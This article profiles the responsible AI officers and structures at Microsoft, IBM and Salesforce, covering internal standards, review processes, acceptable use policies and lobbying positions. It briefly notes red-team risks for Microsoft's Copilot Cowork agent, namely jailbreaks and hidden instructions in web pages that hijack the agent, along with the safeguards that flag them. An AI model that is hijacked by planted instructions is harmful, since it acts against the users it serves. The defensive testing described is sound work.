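# Chief responsible AI and AI ethics officers at Microsoft, IBM, Salesforce and Google

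## What these posts are, and Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI

Responsible AI is the corporate name for work meant to keep AI systems fair, safe, private, transparent and accountable. In about 2018, large technology companies began to assign that work to a named executive or board. Microsoft has a chief responsible AI officer, IBM an AI Ethics Board, Salesforce an Office of Ethical and Humane Use, and Google a set of AI Principles with several executives responsible for them. The people in these posts usually start with the company's AI principles, a short public statement of the values its AI should respect, and turn them into an internal standard that product teams must follow. Staff then check products against the standard in a pre-release review.

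A responsible AI officer deals with what the company builds around a model, who may buy it and on what conditions. The model itself often comes from another company. Safety researchers, by contrast, change the model, for example by training it to refuse dangerous requests.

At first these officers had only their own companies' promises to uphold. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 now bans some uses of AI, regulates others according to their risk and places duties on makers of general-purpose models. US states have passed narrower laws, such as California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Companies also made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, such as testing models for security risks before release. Microsoft and Google signed in July, and IBM and Salesforce signed in September.

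### From a committee to an office

Microsoft started with an advisory committee called Aether, short for AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research. Eric Horvitz, a physician and computer scientist who then ran Microsoft's research labs, chaired it. Horvitz told an audience at Carnegie Mellon University in April 2018 that Microsoft had cut off significant sales because of the committee's advice, and had written limits on use into other contracts. He did not name the customers, so outsiders cannot judge how large or awkward those sales were.

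In 2019 Microsoft added a permanent office with rules to administer. Natasha Crampton, who set it up, had been lead counsel to Aether, according to a speaker's biography, UN Global Compact's *Natasha Crampton*. She became Microsoft's first chief responsible AI officer the same year, according to a second biography, Asia Tech x Singapore's *Natasha Crampton*. She still holds the post. Euronews published an interview with her in July, *'AI sovereignty doesn't mean doing it alone,' says Microsoft's AI responsibility chief* (2026), and Microsoft's policy blog carried a post under her name and title on 1 September 2026.

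Several colleagues have similar-sounding jobs. Sarah Bird, whose title in 2025 was chief product officer of responsible AI, works on the engineering of testing tools and filters that product teams and customers use. Steph Ballard, director of responsible AI practice, helps write baseline requirements for the teams that build AI, according to the University of Washington Information School's *Alum leads Microsoft's efforts to 'get it right' on AI safety* (2026). Jenny Lay-Flurrie, formerly the chief accessibility officer, has headed the Trusted Technology Group since February 2026. Responsible AI is one of six subjects GeekWire lists under that group, along with others such as accessibility, privacy and enterprise resilience.

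The Responsible AI Council sits above all of these. Brad Smith, the company's vice chair and president, and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer and executive vice president of AI, lead it, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (2023) shows that they also oversaw it in 2023. The Council holds quarterly oversight meetings, and its members are corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and the other parts of the business. Below them, "champions" in the product groups do the daily work. Responsible AI leaders also regularly brief a committee of the board of directors.

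This arrangement gives Crampton access to people who can require product teams to comply, but the executives who oversee her programme also have products to ship. Scott in particular is responsible for Microsoft's AI strategy and, with Smith, for setting limits on it.

### The Responsible AI Standard

Crampton's office works from an internal standard whose first version dates from 2019. The second version, which Microsoft published in June 2022, divided the company's six AI principles (fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, accountability) into 17 goals, each with requirements that a team could meet or fail. At the same time, Crampton announced that because of the standard, Microsoft would retire the parts of its Azure Face service that inferred a person's emotional state, gender or age from an image. Her reasons included the lack of scientific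 agreement on what "emotions" are and the risk of discrimination.

After generative AI arrived, Microsoft added to the rules piecemeal. It wrote generative AI requirements in 2023, and in 2024 and 2025 it issued guidance on systems that remember their users, operate a computer or act with growing autonomy. Over the following year, more than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rewrite the whole document.

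The 2026 version has two chapters. The Developer Chapter covers what Microsoft builds: AI models, platform services that customers use to build their own systems, and finished applications, including those made for a single customer. The new Deployer Chapter covers AI applications that Microsoft gets from other companies and provides to its staff or to outside users.

The Developer Chapter divides its requirements into core and scenario requirements. Core requirements apply to everything at a given layer, so every model must meet the core list for models. Scenario requirements apply only when a product has a particular feature or use, such as acting as an agent or holding open-ended personal conversations. The first core requirement is to "know" the technology, which means working out which scenarios apply. One scenario is covered by a new Sensitive Interactions Policy, which requires teams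 to use techniques against human-like behaviour in chatbots and set limits that help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people.

This design lets the office respond quickly to a new capability by adding or rewriting one scenario and leaving the rest alone. Microsoft also checked the structure against more than 100 current and proposed laws. The risk is that a team may misread its own product at the "know" stage and miss requirements that should have applied.

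The scenario requirements lead to a separate policy for the most capable models. Microsoft first published this policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, in February 2025. It sets out how the company tracks abilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It also commits Microsoft to pausing development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. An update in early 2026 clarified how the company tracks harmful manipulation and loss of control. Microsoft says the update changed what it discloses but not its operational policy.

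### One product through Sensitive Use review

The office's closest contact with individual products comes through Sensitive Use review. A product or customer project goes to review if foreseeable use or misuse could:

- affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, as with a system that decides who gets healthcare first;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as with safety alarms in a factory;
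- restrict or undermine human rights, as with cameras in public spaces that might deter people from assembling.

Microsoft put Copilot Cowork through this review in 2026 because Cowork can send emails and rearrange calendars inside a company's Microsoft 365 account. Cowork is an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps, using tools and taking actions.

The Sensitive Uses team and the AI Red Team, which attacks Microsoft's products to find their weaknesses, first listed the main risks: jailbreaks (prompts written to get round safeguards), harmful content, inaccuracy, and instructions hidden in a web page or document that hijack the agent. The team building Cowork then ran its own tests for these risks and added safeguards. Cowork acts only within the user's existing permissions, refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance, and flags suspected hidden instructions.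 It asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user's first instruction already gave permission. Cowork went to early customers in late March 2026 and to everyone else in June.

Microsoft writes that the tests found "a higher degree of resistance" to these risks, but gives no scores or point of comparison. Under the exception for prior permission, a user who tells the agent at the outset to deal with the inbox may have approved many emails without seeing them.

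A second case is Copilot Health, an assistant that takes health questions and can also access users' medical records and data from wearable devices. The review team worried that users would leave out important details, such as a recent long flight when asking about calf pain, so the product team designed the assistant to ask follow-up questions. More than 250 clinicians helped evaluate it, and the May 2026 launch was limited to selected adults in the United States.

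Microsoft counted over 450 Sensitive Use cases from July 2025 to June 2026, and over 1,900 since 2019, so roughly a quarter of all cases came in that year. More than 30% involved agents or similar autonomy, and nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers. In the same twelve months, nearly 2,500 generative AI cases went through a broader review process. In that review, an employee answers a few factual questions about the product, and software assigns the requirements. This is probably the only way to handle so many cases, but it makes the initial sorting depend on what the product's own team reports. Microsoft added quality checks to that step during the year.

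All these figures count submissions. In its account of the reviews, Microsoft does not say how many products the office refused, delayed or changed, and the two Sensitive Use cases it describes at length both end in a launch. The closest thing to a veto is in the Deployer Chapter, where deployments in restricted categories "cannot proceed". Staff review Sensitive Uses, by contrast, to decide whether they need more safeguards. Readers of the report cannot tell whether the reviewers are strict or lenient. The office may still stop some projects indirectly, since a team may well drop a hopeless idea before submitting it.

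### The team that closed in 2023

Until March 2023 Microsoft also had an ethics and society team, separate from Crampton's office, that worked directly with product designers. The newsletter Platformer reported that month that Microsoft had eliminated the team in a round of 10,000 job cuts. The team had about 30 people at its largest, in 2020, but a reorganisation in October 2022 had already reduced it to about seven. Platformer had a recording of the meeting where John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, explained the 2022 cut. He said Scott and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, were applying very high pressure to get OpenAI's latest models to customers fast.

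Former members told Platformer that product teams often did not know how to apply the Office of Responsible AI's principles, and that their own job had been to show them how. Microsoft replied that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI over the previous six years, in product teams and in Crampton's office. In a blog post that May, Crampton wrote that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time, and announced more hiring. A year later the company reported over 400, more than half of them full time.

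These numbers are fair evidence against the charge that Microsoft was giving up on responsible AI, but weaker evidence against the former employees' complaint. They objected to losing people skilled at working directly with designers while the company was rushing out its first products built on OpenAI's models. Crampton's office survived the cuts, and nothing in the episode suggests that it could have prevented them.

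Other companies were cutting similar teams too. Meta broke up its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022, Twitter dismissed most of its machine-learning ethics team after Elon Musk bought the company that autumn, and Twitch cut its own in March 2023.

### Cutting off an Israeli military unit

In August 2025 the Guardian and the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft had said in May that its reviews had found no evidence of its technology being used to harm people in Gaza. After the report, it opened a new review with the law firm Covington & Burling.

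On 25 September Smith told employees that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled" certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account. Smith cited Microsoft's terms of service and its principle, which he said went back two decades, of not providing technology for mass surveillance of civilians. He credited the newspaper's reporting, because Microsoft's privacy commitments kept the company from looking at the customer's stored data.

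In his message, Smith announced the decision as the company's and did not attribute any of it to Crampton or a Sensitive Use review. As far as the public record shows, Smith, as president, made the decision with outside lawyers and acted on it by enforcing a contract.

The review process would have struggled to catch this use because it covers AI products before release and custom systems that Microsoft's own staff build. A customer who rents storage and builds a surveillance system on it does not have to submit anything for review. Journalists found this use, although it fits the human rights criterion almost word for word. The control that applies to such conduct is the acceptable use policy, the contract terms that restrict what customers may do, and Microsoft can enforce it only after somebody notices a breach.

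### Who owns the code for Microsoft's models

In September 2026 Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's MAI models, published its own draft rules, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, and opened a public consultation on them. The draft runs to 37 pages and will guide model development from 2027, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. It ranks human control above capability and finishing a task, and requires models to accept shutdown, as THE Journal (September 2026) reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*.

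Mustafa Suleyman, the division's chief executive, described the code as a constitution of sorts for future models in a Reuters interview carried by Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). He also leads the division's superintelligence team, whose stated aim is to build what Microsoft AI calls "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that stays within limits and serves people. The code therefore appears to belong to Suleyman rather than Crampton.

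The Responsible AI Standard sets out what employees should do before a release, while the code describes how a model should behave, but both will apply to the same products. One of Microsoft's examples of the Standard at work is MAI-Thinking-1, the division's general-purpose reasoning model, which reached public preview in August 2026. Presumably Microsoft will keep using the Standard to decide whether such a model ships. But the people who build Microsoft's models are now writing the document about the models' values, and the company's responsible AI officer is not its public author.

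### What Smith and Crampton have asked of governments

Smith began by calling for a licensing system in a speech in Washington in May 2023. Developers would need permission from a new US agency to build or release certain AI models. He also wanted licences for the data centres running those models, which would have covered Microsoft's own cloud business, and compulsory "safety brakes" for AI that controls critical infrastructure such as the electricity grid. That September he supported licensing again before a Senate subcommittee. IBM opposed licensing, and critics argued that it would protect the few companies rich enough to comply.

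Crampton's public role has been more diplomatic. She sat in a personal capacity on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, and in September 2024 she and Smith published a post on Microsoft's blog about goals and lessons for global governance. In the Euronews interview of July 2026, she argued that a country seeking "AI sovereignty", or control over its own AI, does not have to do everything alone. That view is reasonable, and it also suits Microsoft's commercial interests because the company sells cloud services abroad.

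In 2025 Microsoft put more emphasis on growth. Smith's testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee that May dealt mainly with infrastructure, skills and exports. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta were urging the Senate to impose a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The 2026 transparency report, which has a foreword by Crampton, takes a middle position. It mentions concern that broad or prescriptive rules could slow adoption, and also that gaps in regulation could undermine trust.

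By October 2026 Smith was calling AI significantly under-regulated. He told the BBC that a washing machine is subject to more safety rules (Woollacott, 2026, *Right now, your washing machine is subject to more safety rules*). He asked for kill switches, a legal duty to write incident reports and inform victims, and evaluation of new AI technology by independent government bodies. He said Britain was best placed to lead.

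The kill switch closely resembles the 2023 safety brake. The larger change is from permission to inspection, because a government evaluation falls short of a licence unless failing it can block a release. Microsoft already does voluntarily much of what Smith now wants to make compulsory. It has agreements with the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that let outside experts test its models, and its security rules for developers cover reliable shutdown mechanisms. Such a law would be less of a burden for Microsoft than for a rival that does neither.

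## IBM's AI Ethics Board and the people who have chaired it

IBM put a board with two chairs in charge of responsible AI, whereas Microsoft gave the job to one executive. Christina Montgomery, a lawyer and IBM's chief privacy officer, and Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist who studies AI at IBM Research, chaired the board together from 2019. Montgomery left in May 2025. By July 2026, IBM had renamed the AI Ethics Board the Responsible Technology Board and listed Betsy Greytok and Rossi as its chairs.

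IBM seems to have paired a lawyer with a researcher for practical reasons. It built its AI controls by expanding its existing privacy programme, according to its report on the board's first five years (IBM, 2024). The resulting Integrated Governance Program handles data, privacy and AI together and has a privacy and AI lead in each business unit. Montgomery, who ran the programme, could get the units to follow a procedure, while Rossi could judge what an AI system was likely to do.

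### From principles to a board

In 2015 IBM created the post of AI ethics global leader, which Rossi came to hold. A year later it helped found the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition that promotes responsible AI. It published its Principles for Trust and Transparency in 2018 and gave the board its mandate in 2019. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, IBM made an early commitment that the board would "discuss, advise and guide (eventually govern)" the company's AI work. By 2024 IBM was describing the board's mission as governance and decision-making.

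IBM changed the board's name between November 2024, when its five-year report still used the old one, and February 2026, when its website used the new one. The change may have followed the name of Montgomery's department, which was already called the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology in 2024. The board also works on other emerging technologies, such as quantum computing.

IBM's current principles are that technology should augment human capabilities, rest on responsible data governance, and be open and transparent. IBM also lists four "pillars" of a trustworthy AI system: transparency, fairness and human value alignment, robustness, and privacy. In 2024 it listed five, with explainability as a separate pillar and no mention of value alignment. IBM now expects a system's behaviour to fit relevant human values both when it writes text and when it carries out tasks. It also asks teams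 to consider human agency, the wellbeing of society and the environment.

### How a project reaches the board

A review starts inside the business unit, with an employee called an AI Ethics Focal Point. The Focal Point asks what data went into the technology, who will use it and where, and whether someone could repurpose it in a harmful way. Focal Points deal with many concerns themselves and forward a project to the board when it needs further review. The reviewers then set guardrails for that particular use. The Policy Advisory Committee, a group of IBM's most senior leaders, sits above the board.

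Jon Lester, who headed HR technology at IBM, took proposals to the board several times before becoming a member. In comments IBM published for the board's fifth anniversary, he called the experience "hugely beneficial" and said the board's advice helped ensure that humans would keep making decisions about humans. His account makes the board sound more like an adviser than an inspector. Other members in 2024 included the head of product management for IBM's data and AI software, who, like the executives above Crampton, also had products to sell.

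IBM's five-year report has no figures for how many projects the board reviewed, changed or refused. Microsoft does publish the number of its Sensitive Use cases. A count of IBM's board cases would still be hard to interpret, because the Focal Points decide which projects reach the board.

Greytok and Rossi compare governance to the brakes on a car, which "give us the ability to drive faster". The comparison may well encourage teams to bring projects in for review early, when changes are easier to make, but it is less useful for projects that should not go ahead at all.

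### The Risk Atlas

The board wrote a white paper on the risks of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. In 2024 IBM used the paper as the basis for the AI Risk Atlas, a free catalogue of more than 60 risks with practical examples. IBM then added the catalogue to watsonx.governance, the software it sells to companies for managing their AI. A customer answers a questionnaire about a planned use, and the software draws up a profile of the relevant risks, which the customer can use to choose safeguards.

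This makes the board useful to IBM for more than preventing trouble. It also gives IBM a commercial interest in the subject, since laws requiring companies to document their AI would probably help IBM sell the software.

### Giving up facial recognition

In June 2020 Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, wrote to members of Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software. Montgomery (2023) told the Senate in *Testimony of Christina Montgomery* that the AI Ethics Board had been "central" to the decision. She cited the technology's risk and the public debate about its use as the reasons.

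The board therefore seems to have helped end a line of products, which goes further than setting guardrails for a single project. But the evidence is one sentence from the board's co-chair, in testimony urging other companies to set up similar boards. "Central" could mean that the board proposed the withdrawal or that it reviewed Krishna's plan. IBM also left the episode out of its five-year report, which has a chapter on the board's influence. Microsoft's later changes to Azure Face are easier to trace because Crampton announced them herself.

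IBM gave up "general-purpose" facial recognition, a product that any customer could adapt to any use, but did not promise to avoid every system that matches faces.

### Montgomery and Altman before the Senate

Montgomery had been a managing attorney, cybersecurity counsel and secretary to IBM's board of directors before she took over privacy, according to Tapestry Networks' *Christina Montgomery*. She and Paula Goldman of Salesforce sat on the National AI Advisory Committee, set up in 2022 to advise the US president.

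On 16 May 2023 she testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee alongside Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of current AI. She asked Congress to adopt precision regulation, IBM's term for regulating particular uses of AI according to their risk, and not the technology itself. It had four elements:

- stricter rules for riskier uses, so that a system supporting decisions on credit or housing faces more of them than a chatbot recommending restaurants;
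- clear official guidance on which uses count as high-risk;
- disclosure, both to people who are dealing with an AI system and by developers about a model's performance and training data;
- compulsory impact assessments for high-risk uses, including tests for bias.

Altman instead wanted a new agency that would license the most capable models and could take a licence away. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) records Senator Lindsey Graham asking each witness about the idea. Marcus agreed that there should be an agency. Montgomery said, "I don't think so". Asked whether developers should need a licence, she replied, "some of them, potentially, yes".

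She told Senator Chris Coons that existing regulators could already act in their own fields, and that she did not want to delay rules for present risks. Coons objected that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed. When Senator Cory Booker later asked if she could imagine needing a nimble agency to monitor AI, she said "absolutely", which suggested she was less opposed to an agency than her first answer had implied. IBM's official position on licensing was firmer than hers. Its five-year report lists opposition to a licensing regime among its policies, whereas Smith at Microsoft wanted one.

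### The argument over precision regulation

Montgomery compared AI to a wrench, which can assemble a desk or help build an aeroplane. The rules for each product depend on its use. Similarly, a bank that uses a model to judge loan applications knows more about the likely harm than the model's developer does, so it makes sense to give the bank its own duties. Lending rules also stay relevant when the technology changes. Regulating uses suits IBM too, because it sells mainly to businesses and releases its Granite models openly, and licensing would burden anyone who publishes a model.

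General-purpose models are hard to regulate by use because they have no single use. Senator Mazie Hirono pointed out at the hearing that the same tool can write a joke or produce material for election fraud. Altman suggested that a model able to help create novel biological agents should need a licence. Such a model is dangerous before anyone declares a use for it, and a person planning an attack would not submit an impact assessment. A law on uses could punish that person afterwards, but preventing the harm may require checking the model before release.

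IBM's fullest reply is its 2025 letter to the White House, *RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*. The letter cited a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, which found that leading models gave would-be attackers no more help with biological attacks than a simple web search. IBM accepted that foundation models might need new kinds of rules "at some point", but thought untested rules were too risky.

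That is a fair argument about timing, but it relies on tests of models now more than two years old. If newer models do give such help, IBM's own reasoning points towards regulating them. Montgomery's 2023 proposals also went somewhat beyond regulating uses, since they would have required developers to disclose information about a model regardless of how customers used it.

### IBM's position in 2025 and 2026

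The White House letter Montgomery signed on 28 February 2025 was softer than her testimony. In 2023 she had wanted Congress to require impact assessments for high-risk uses, but in the letter IBM listed "voluntary" assessments as a possible control and asked Congress not to mandate third-party audits.

In the letter, IBM also called for federal preemption, meaning a US federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. It argued that state bills with conflicting definitions and duties were "poised to wreak havoc" on the American AI industry. Montgomery (2023), in *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, had already listed preemption among IBM's positions, along with enforcement by regulators instead of private lawsuits. That list also included impact assessments for high-risk systems, but by 2025 IBM wanted a federal law that would replace state rules with much lighter ones.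 The most likely explanation is the arrival of a new administration, whose approach IBM praised in the letter's opening paragraph.

In May 2025 Montgomery became chief privacy and trust officer at General Motors. IBM would not say whether it planned to replace her, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM Hires IBM’s Top AI Governance Lawyer as Ex-Law Head Exits* (2025). IBM kept the policy after she left. That July David Cox, who leads IBM Research's work on AI models, told a Senate banking subcommittee that a model summarising financial filings should face different rules from one that trades on its own (*Testimony of David Cox*, 2025). He wanted Congress to rely on existing regulators, and said that one of the biggest risks was that industry would adopt AI too slowly.

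In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws on AI developers' liability and to avoid creating a new rulemaking agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). Both requests are close to what IBM had sought. The plan would also shield developers from lawsuits, which fits less well with IBM's stated view that those who create AI should be accountable and not immune from liability. A draft bill in June proposed preempting state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The debate continued in December.

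IBM takes a similar line abroad. In October 2026, Sandip Patel, who runs its business in India and South Asia, praised India for regulating AI without stifling innovation and investment (IANS, *India regulating AI without stifling innovation and investment*, 2026).

### Rossi's research

Rossi has been a chair throughout while continuing to work as a scientist. In Carnegie Council's *Can You Code Gut Feeling?* (2022), she told an interviewer that she divided her time between research, IBM's internal policies and outside groups such as policymakers. Her title has since changed from AI ethics global leader to global leader for responsible AI and AI governance.

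Much of her research tries to combine two older kinds of AI. Rossi (2019) explained in *Building Trust In Artificial Intelligence* that systems based on rules and logic can account for their answers, but work only if their designers can foresee every situation. Systems that learn from examples can handle vaguer problems. Her work on "fast and slow" AI borrows from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of quick intuition and slow deliberation. A fast component proposes an answer based on past experience. A supervising component then estimates whether that answer is good enough, given the time available. If it isn't, the supervising component calls on a slower one that reasons through the problem.

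She also works on value alignment, which means getting AI systems to act according to human values. Her earlier research on preferences and collective decision-making applies because people disagree about values, and a system serving a group needs some way to combine their views. This work is in slight tension with IBM's claim that AI is just a tool, since ordinary tools don't need to be aligned with human values and the new pillar on human values governs how the system itself behaves.

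Rossi has also been president of AAAI, the main scientific association for AI. In March 2025, AAAI published a report on the future of AI research by a panel she had convened. Of the 475 people who answered the panel's survey, most of them academics, 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. The field has changed a lot since then.

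## Salesforce's Office of Ethical and Humane Use

Salesforce mainly sells software that other organisations use for sales, marketing and customer service. Much of the harm its products could do depends on how those customers use them, so its Office of Ethical and Humane Use deals with customers' conduct as well as the company's own products. Paula Goldman has led the office since January 2019 and was still its chief ethical and humane use officer in September 2026.

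### A protest over a border contract

In June 2018, more than 650 Salesforce employees signed a letter asking Marc Benioff, the chief executive, to re-examine the company's contract with US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). The Trump administration was then separating migrant children from their parents at the Mexican border. CBP used three Salesforce products to recruit staff and "manage border activities", according to Bloomberg's *Salesforce Staff Ask CEO to Revisit Ties With Border Agency*. In the letter, which Gizmodo quoted, the employees objected most to the use of Service Cloud, a program for handling enquiries and cases.

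Benioff replied on 27 June in a memo, which Fortune published in *Marc Benioff Is 'Proud' of Salesforce Employees Protesting Contracts With Border Authorities* (2018). He called the separations immoral but kept the contract, which dated from that March, saying the software was not involved in them. Salesforce also pledged $1 million to help the families. In July RAICES, a Texas nonprofit working with separated families, refused a $250,000 donation from the company, as Bach (2018) reported in *Why a Nonprofit That Helps Separated Migrant Families Turned Down a $250,000*.

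On 10 December Salesforce (2018) announced that Goldman would join as its first chief ethical and humane use officer. She came from Omidyar Network, the investment firm of eBay's founder, and had already sat on an advisory council for the new office. She was to develop a framework for the ethical use of technology across the company. She reported to Tony Prophet, the chief equality officer, who had met some of the protesting employees in June.

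The announcement did not mention the border contract. In a September 2026 CXOTalk interview (*Salesforce's Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer*), Goldman said the office grew out of questions from leaders and employees about advanced technology, especially AI. Given the timing, the protest was probably one reason Salesforce created the office, but the company gave her a much wider job than judging one contract.

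That job has since moved closer to the products. Salesforce's *Paula Goldman* (2021), a company biography, describes her task as creating "ethical technology that optimizes social benefit". By February 2026, Salesforce (2026) described the aim as "trustworthy technology, with a particular focus on AI and data", and she had also become an executive vice president of product. The second title suggests that she now works within the product organisation rather than under the equality officer. This move should give her better access to engineers, though it also gives her a stake in how well the products sell.

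### What customers may not do

Salesforce restricts how customers use its software through its acceptable use policies. An early and prominent rule, introduced in spring 2019, barred customers from using the software to sell certain firearms to private citizens. The Washington Post reported that May that the change could affect retailers such as Camping World.

The July 2025 wording, in Salesforce's *Acceptable Use and External-Facing Services Policy* (2025), applies worldwide. It covers automatic weapons, 3D-printed guns, guns without serial numbers, and semi-automatic guns that take a detachable magazine and have any of several listed features, such as a folding stock. It also covers some parts, including magazines that hold more than ten rounds. Sales to police forces and armies are exempt. Because the rule restricts how customers use Salesforce's software, a shop could apparently keep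 selling these guns through another supplier's system.

Not every rule in the same policy is about ethics. The policy bars customers from running a gambling operation, using the software where a failure could kill someone, or using it in any way that would "disparage Salesforce".

A separate set of rules covers AI. Under Salesforce's *Artificial Intelligence Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), in its August version, a customer may not use the company's AI to:

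- make automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, unless a human makes the final decision and the people affected can get an explanation of the AI's role;
- take part in automated decisions on payday loans, even if a human makes the final decision;
- give individual medical, legal or financial advice in place of a licensed professional;
- categorise people by characteristics such as race, religion or likelihood of committing a crime;
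- infer the emotions of workers or students, except for medical or safety reasons;
- build facial recognition databases, for example by collecting images from the internet.

Salesforce also bars customers from using generative AI to develop or sell weapons, produce political campaign material for the public, or run sexual chatbots.

Several of these rules, including those on emotions and facial databases, closely follow the EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices. A customer in Texas therefore agrees by contract to some of the limits that the law already places on a customer in France. This is probably the office's widest influence, since few American laws impose similar limits.

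Enforcement is weaker. Breaking either policy is a material breach of the customer's main contract, which normally lets a supplier end the contract. But neither policy provides for inspections or explains how Salesforce would discover a breach, and the AI policy makes customers responsible for deciding whether their use is safe. Salesforce may well first learn of a breach from a journalist or an employee, as with Microsoft's Azure.

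In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Salesforce said it had taken action to prevent the Republican National Committee from using its services in any way that could lead to violence. It did not describe the action in its statement.

### From principles to product controls

Goldman also works through product design. Kathy Baxter, a former user researcher, did much of the early work and built up Salesforce's Ethical AI Practice, a team that helped product developers find and reduce problems such as bias. In 2024 her title was principal architect for responsible AI and technology. Salesforce's *AI's Human Factor* (February 2025) identified Rob Katz as the company's responsible AI co-lead.

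The company's Trusted AI principles, which predate generative AI, are that AI should be responsible, accountable, transparent, empowering and inclusive. In February 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Goldman and Baxter published five guidelines for generative AI:

- Accuracy: the system should tell users when it is unsure of an answer and, where possible, cite its sources.
- Safety: developers should test for bias and harmful output, and protect personal data.
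- Honesty: developers should respect where their data came from, and label content that AI has produced.
- Empowerment: AI should support people's work, with humans keeping the tasks that need their judgement.
- Sustainability: developers should use smaller models where these are good enough, to save energy.

Goldman told CXOTalk that accuracy had moved to the front of the list because generative models can invent facts and give different answers to the same question. A company answering customers' legal questions needs to give the same answer every time.

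These ideas are easiest to see in Agentforce, the company's platform for building AI agents. A customer first sets the agent's goal, the topics it may and may not handle, and when it must pass the conversation to a person. Software rules enforce some of these limits, so those limits don't depend on the model making the right choice. The customer can also restrict the agent to approved information, which makes invented answers less likely.

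Salesforce adds content filters and hidden safety instructions that customers cannot turn off. Before launch, customers can test an agent on artificial data and attack it to look for weaknesses. After launch, an audit trail records what the agent and people did, and customers can set alerts for particular kinds of anomaly.

Goldman's staff also try to break Salesforce's products before release. They check, for example, whether a product works for people with different accents and whether it will comply with requests it should refuse. She described the work as anticipating what could go wrong and deciding what guardrails a product needs. This process sounds more like IBM's advisory board than a formal gate such as Microsoft's Sensitive Use review, although an executive vice president of product presumably has other ways to delay a launch.

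Beyond the fixed controls, customers decide which jobs to give an agent, how freely it may improvise and when it should call a human. Katz describes this as shared responsibility. This makes sense in most cases, because a hospital or bank knows its own work better than Salesforce does. It works less well when the customer's purpose is the problem, since the customer also chooses most of the settings.

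### Selling AI to immigration enforcement

The problem returned with government work in October 2025, when The New York Times obtained documents showing that Salesforce had pitched its technology to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency carrying out the administration's deportation campaign. A five-page memo of 26 August offered help with "talent acquisition" as ICE set out to quickly hire 10,000 new officers and agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff faces new controversy over ICE contract pitch*. An internal presentation outlined how AI could analyse reports to the agency's tip line and support investigations, and a spreadsheet listed other possible contracts.

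Salesforce replied that it had also worked with the Obama and Biden administrations, and that Microsoft, IBM and Palantir had contracts with ICE too. This is a fair answer to the claim that Salesforce was acting unusually, but it does not address whether the proposed uses would comply with the company's own rules.

Whether Salesforce allows a use can depend on the details. Its ban on using its software to run detention centres applies only to the primary operators of private, for-profit facilities in the United States. A contractor that runs such a centre for ICE may not manage it with Salesforce, but ICE itself may be a customer. Software that helps recruiters handle applications would also be acceptable if people made the final hiring decisions.

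The tip line is harder to judge. An agent that summarised tips for an investigator would probably comply. If it ranked named people by how likely they were to have committed a crime, it would come close to breaking the ban on categorising people that way. If its output led to decisions with legal effects, ICE would have to tell the people concerned how the AI had contributed, which an enforcement agency may be very reluctant to do.

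Employees made a similar argument in February 2026, when more than 1,400 signed a letter asking Benioff to cancel all potential business with ICE (Semafor's *Corporate leaders face employee pushback over ICE ties*, 2026). They feared that ICE could use Agentforce to automate work such as handling tips, which would violate the company's ethical use policies (TechTarget's *Salesforce layoffs continue as high-ranking executives leave*). That month Benioff had joked to staff visiting from abroad that ICE agents were in the building watching them, which angered many employees (404 Media's *Marc Benioff 'Jokes' ICE Is Watching Salesforce Employees*).

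The office's role in the ICE pitch is unclear. The Examiner's account of the documents does not mention Goldman or any ethics review. Her staff may have examined the proposals and found them acceptable, or the sales team may have sent them without consulting them. Either way, employees could now cite written rules, whereas in 2018 they had appealed to the company's general commitment to equality.

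Salesforce has continued to pursue government business. At its annual conference in October 2025, one of its executives predicted that government would use AI agents more than any industry, according to Washington Technology's *Salesforce pitches AI agents as the government sheds staff* (2025). By August 2026 the Defense Department had approved Agentforce for sensitive but unclassified work, according to DefenseScoop's *Salesforce previews plans to deliver newly authorized 'AI agents' across DOD* (2026). The ban on developing weapons with generative AI still permits a lot of administrative work for the military.

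### Which work to give to AI

Goldman's book, *Manage the Machine*, published on 15 September 2026, is a guide for managers with chapters on fields such as sales, hiring and law. Her main argument is that a company should ask both whether AI can do a task and whether it should.

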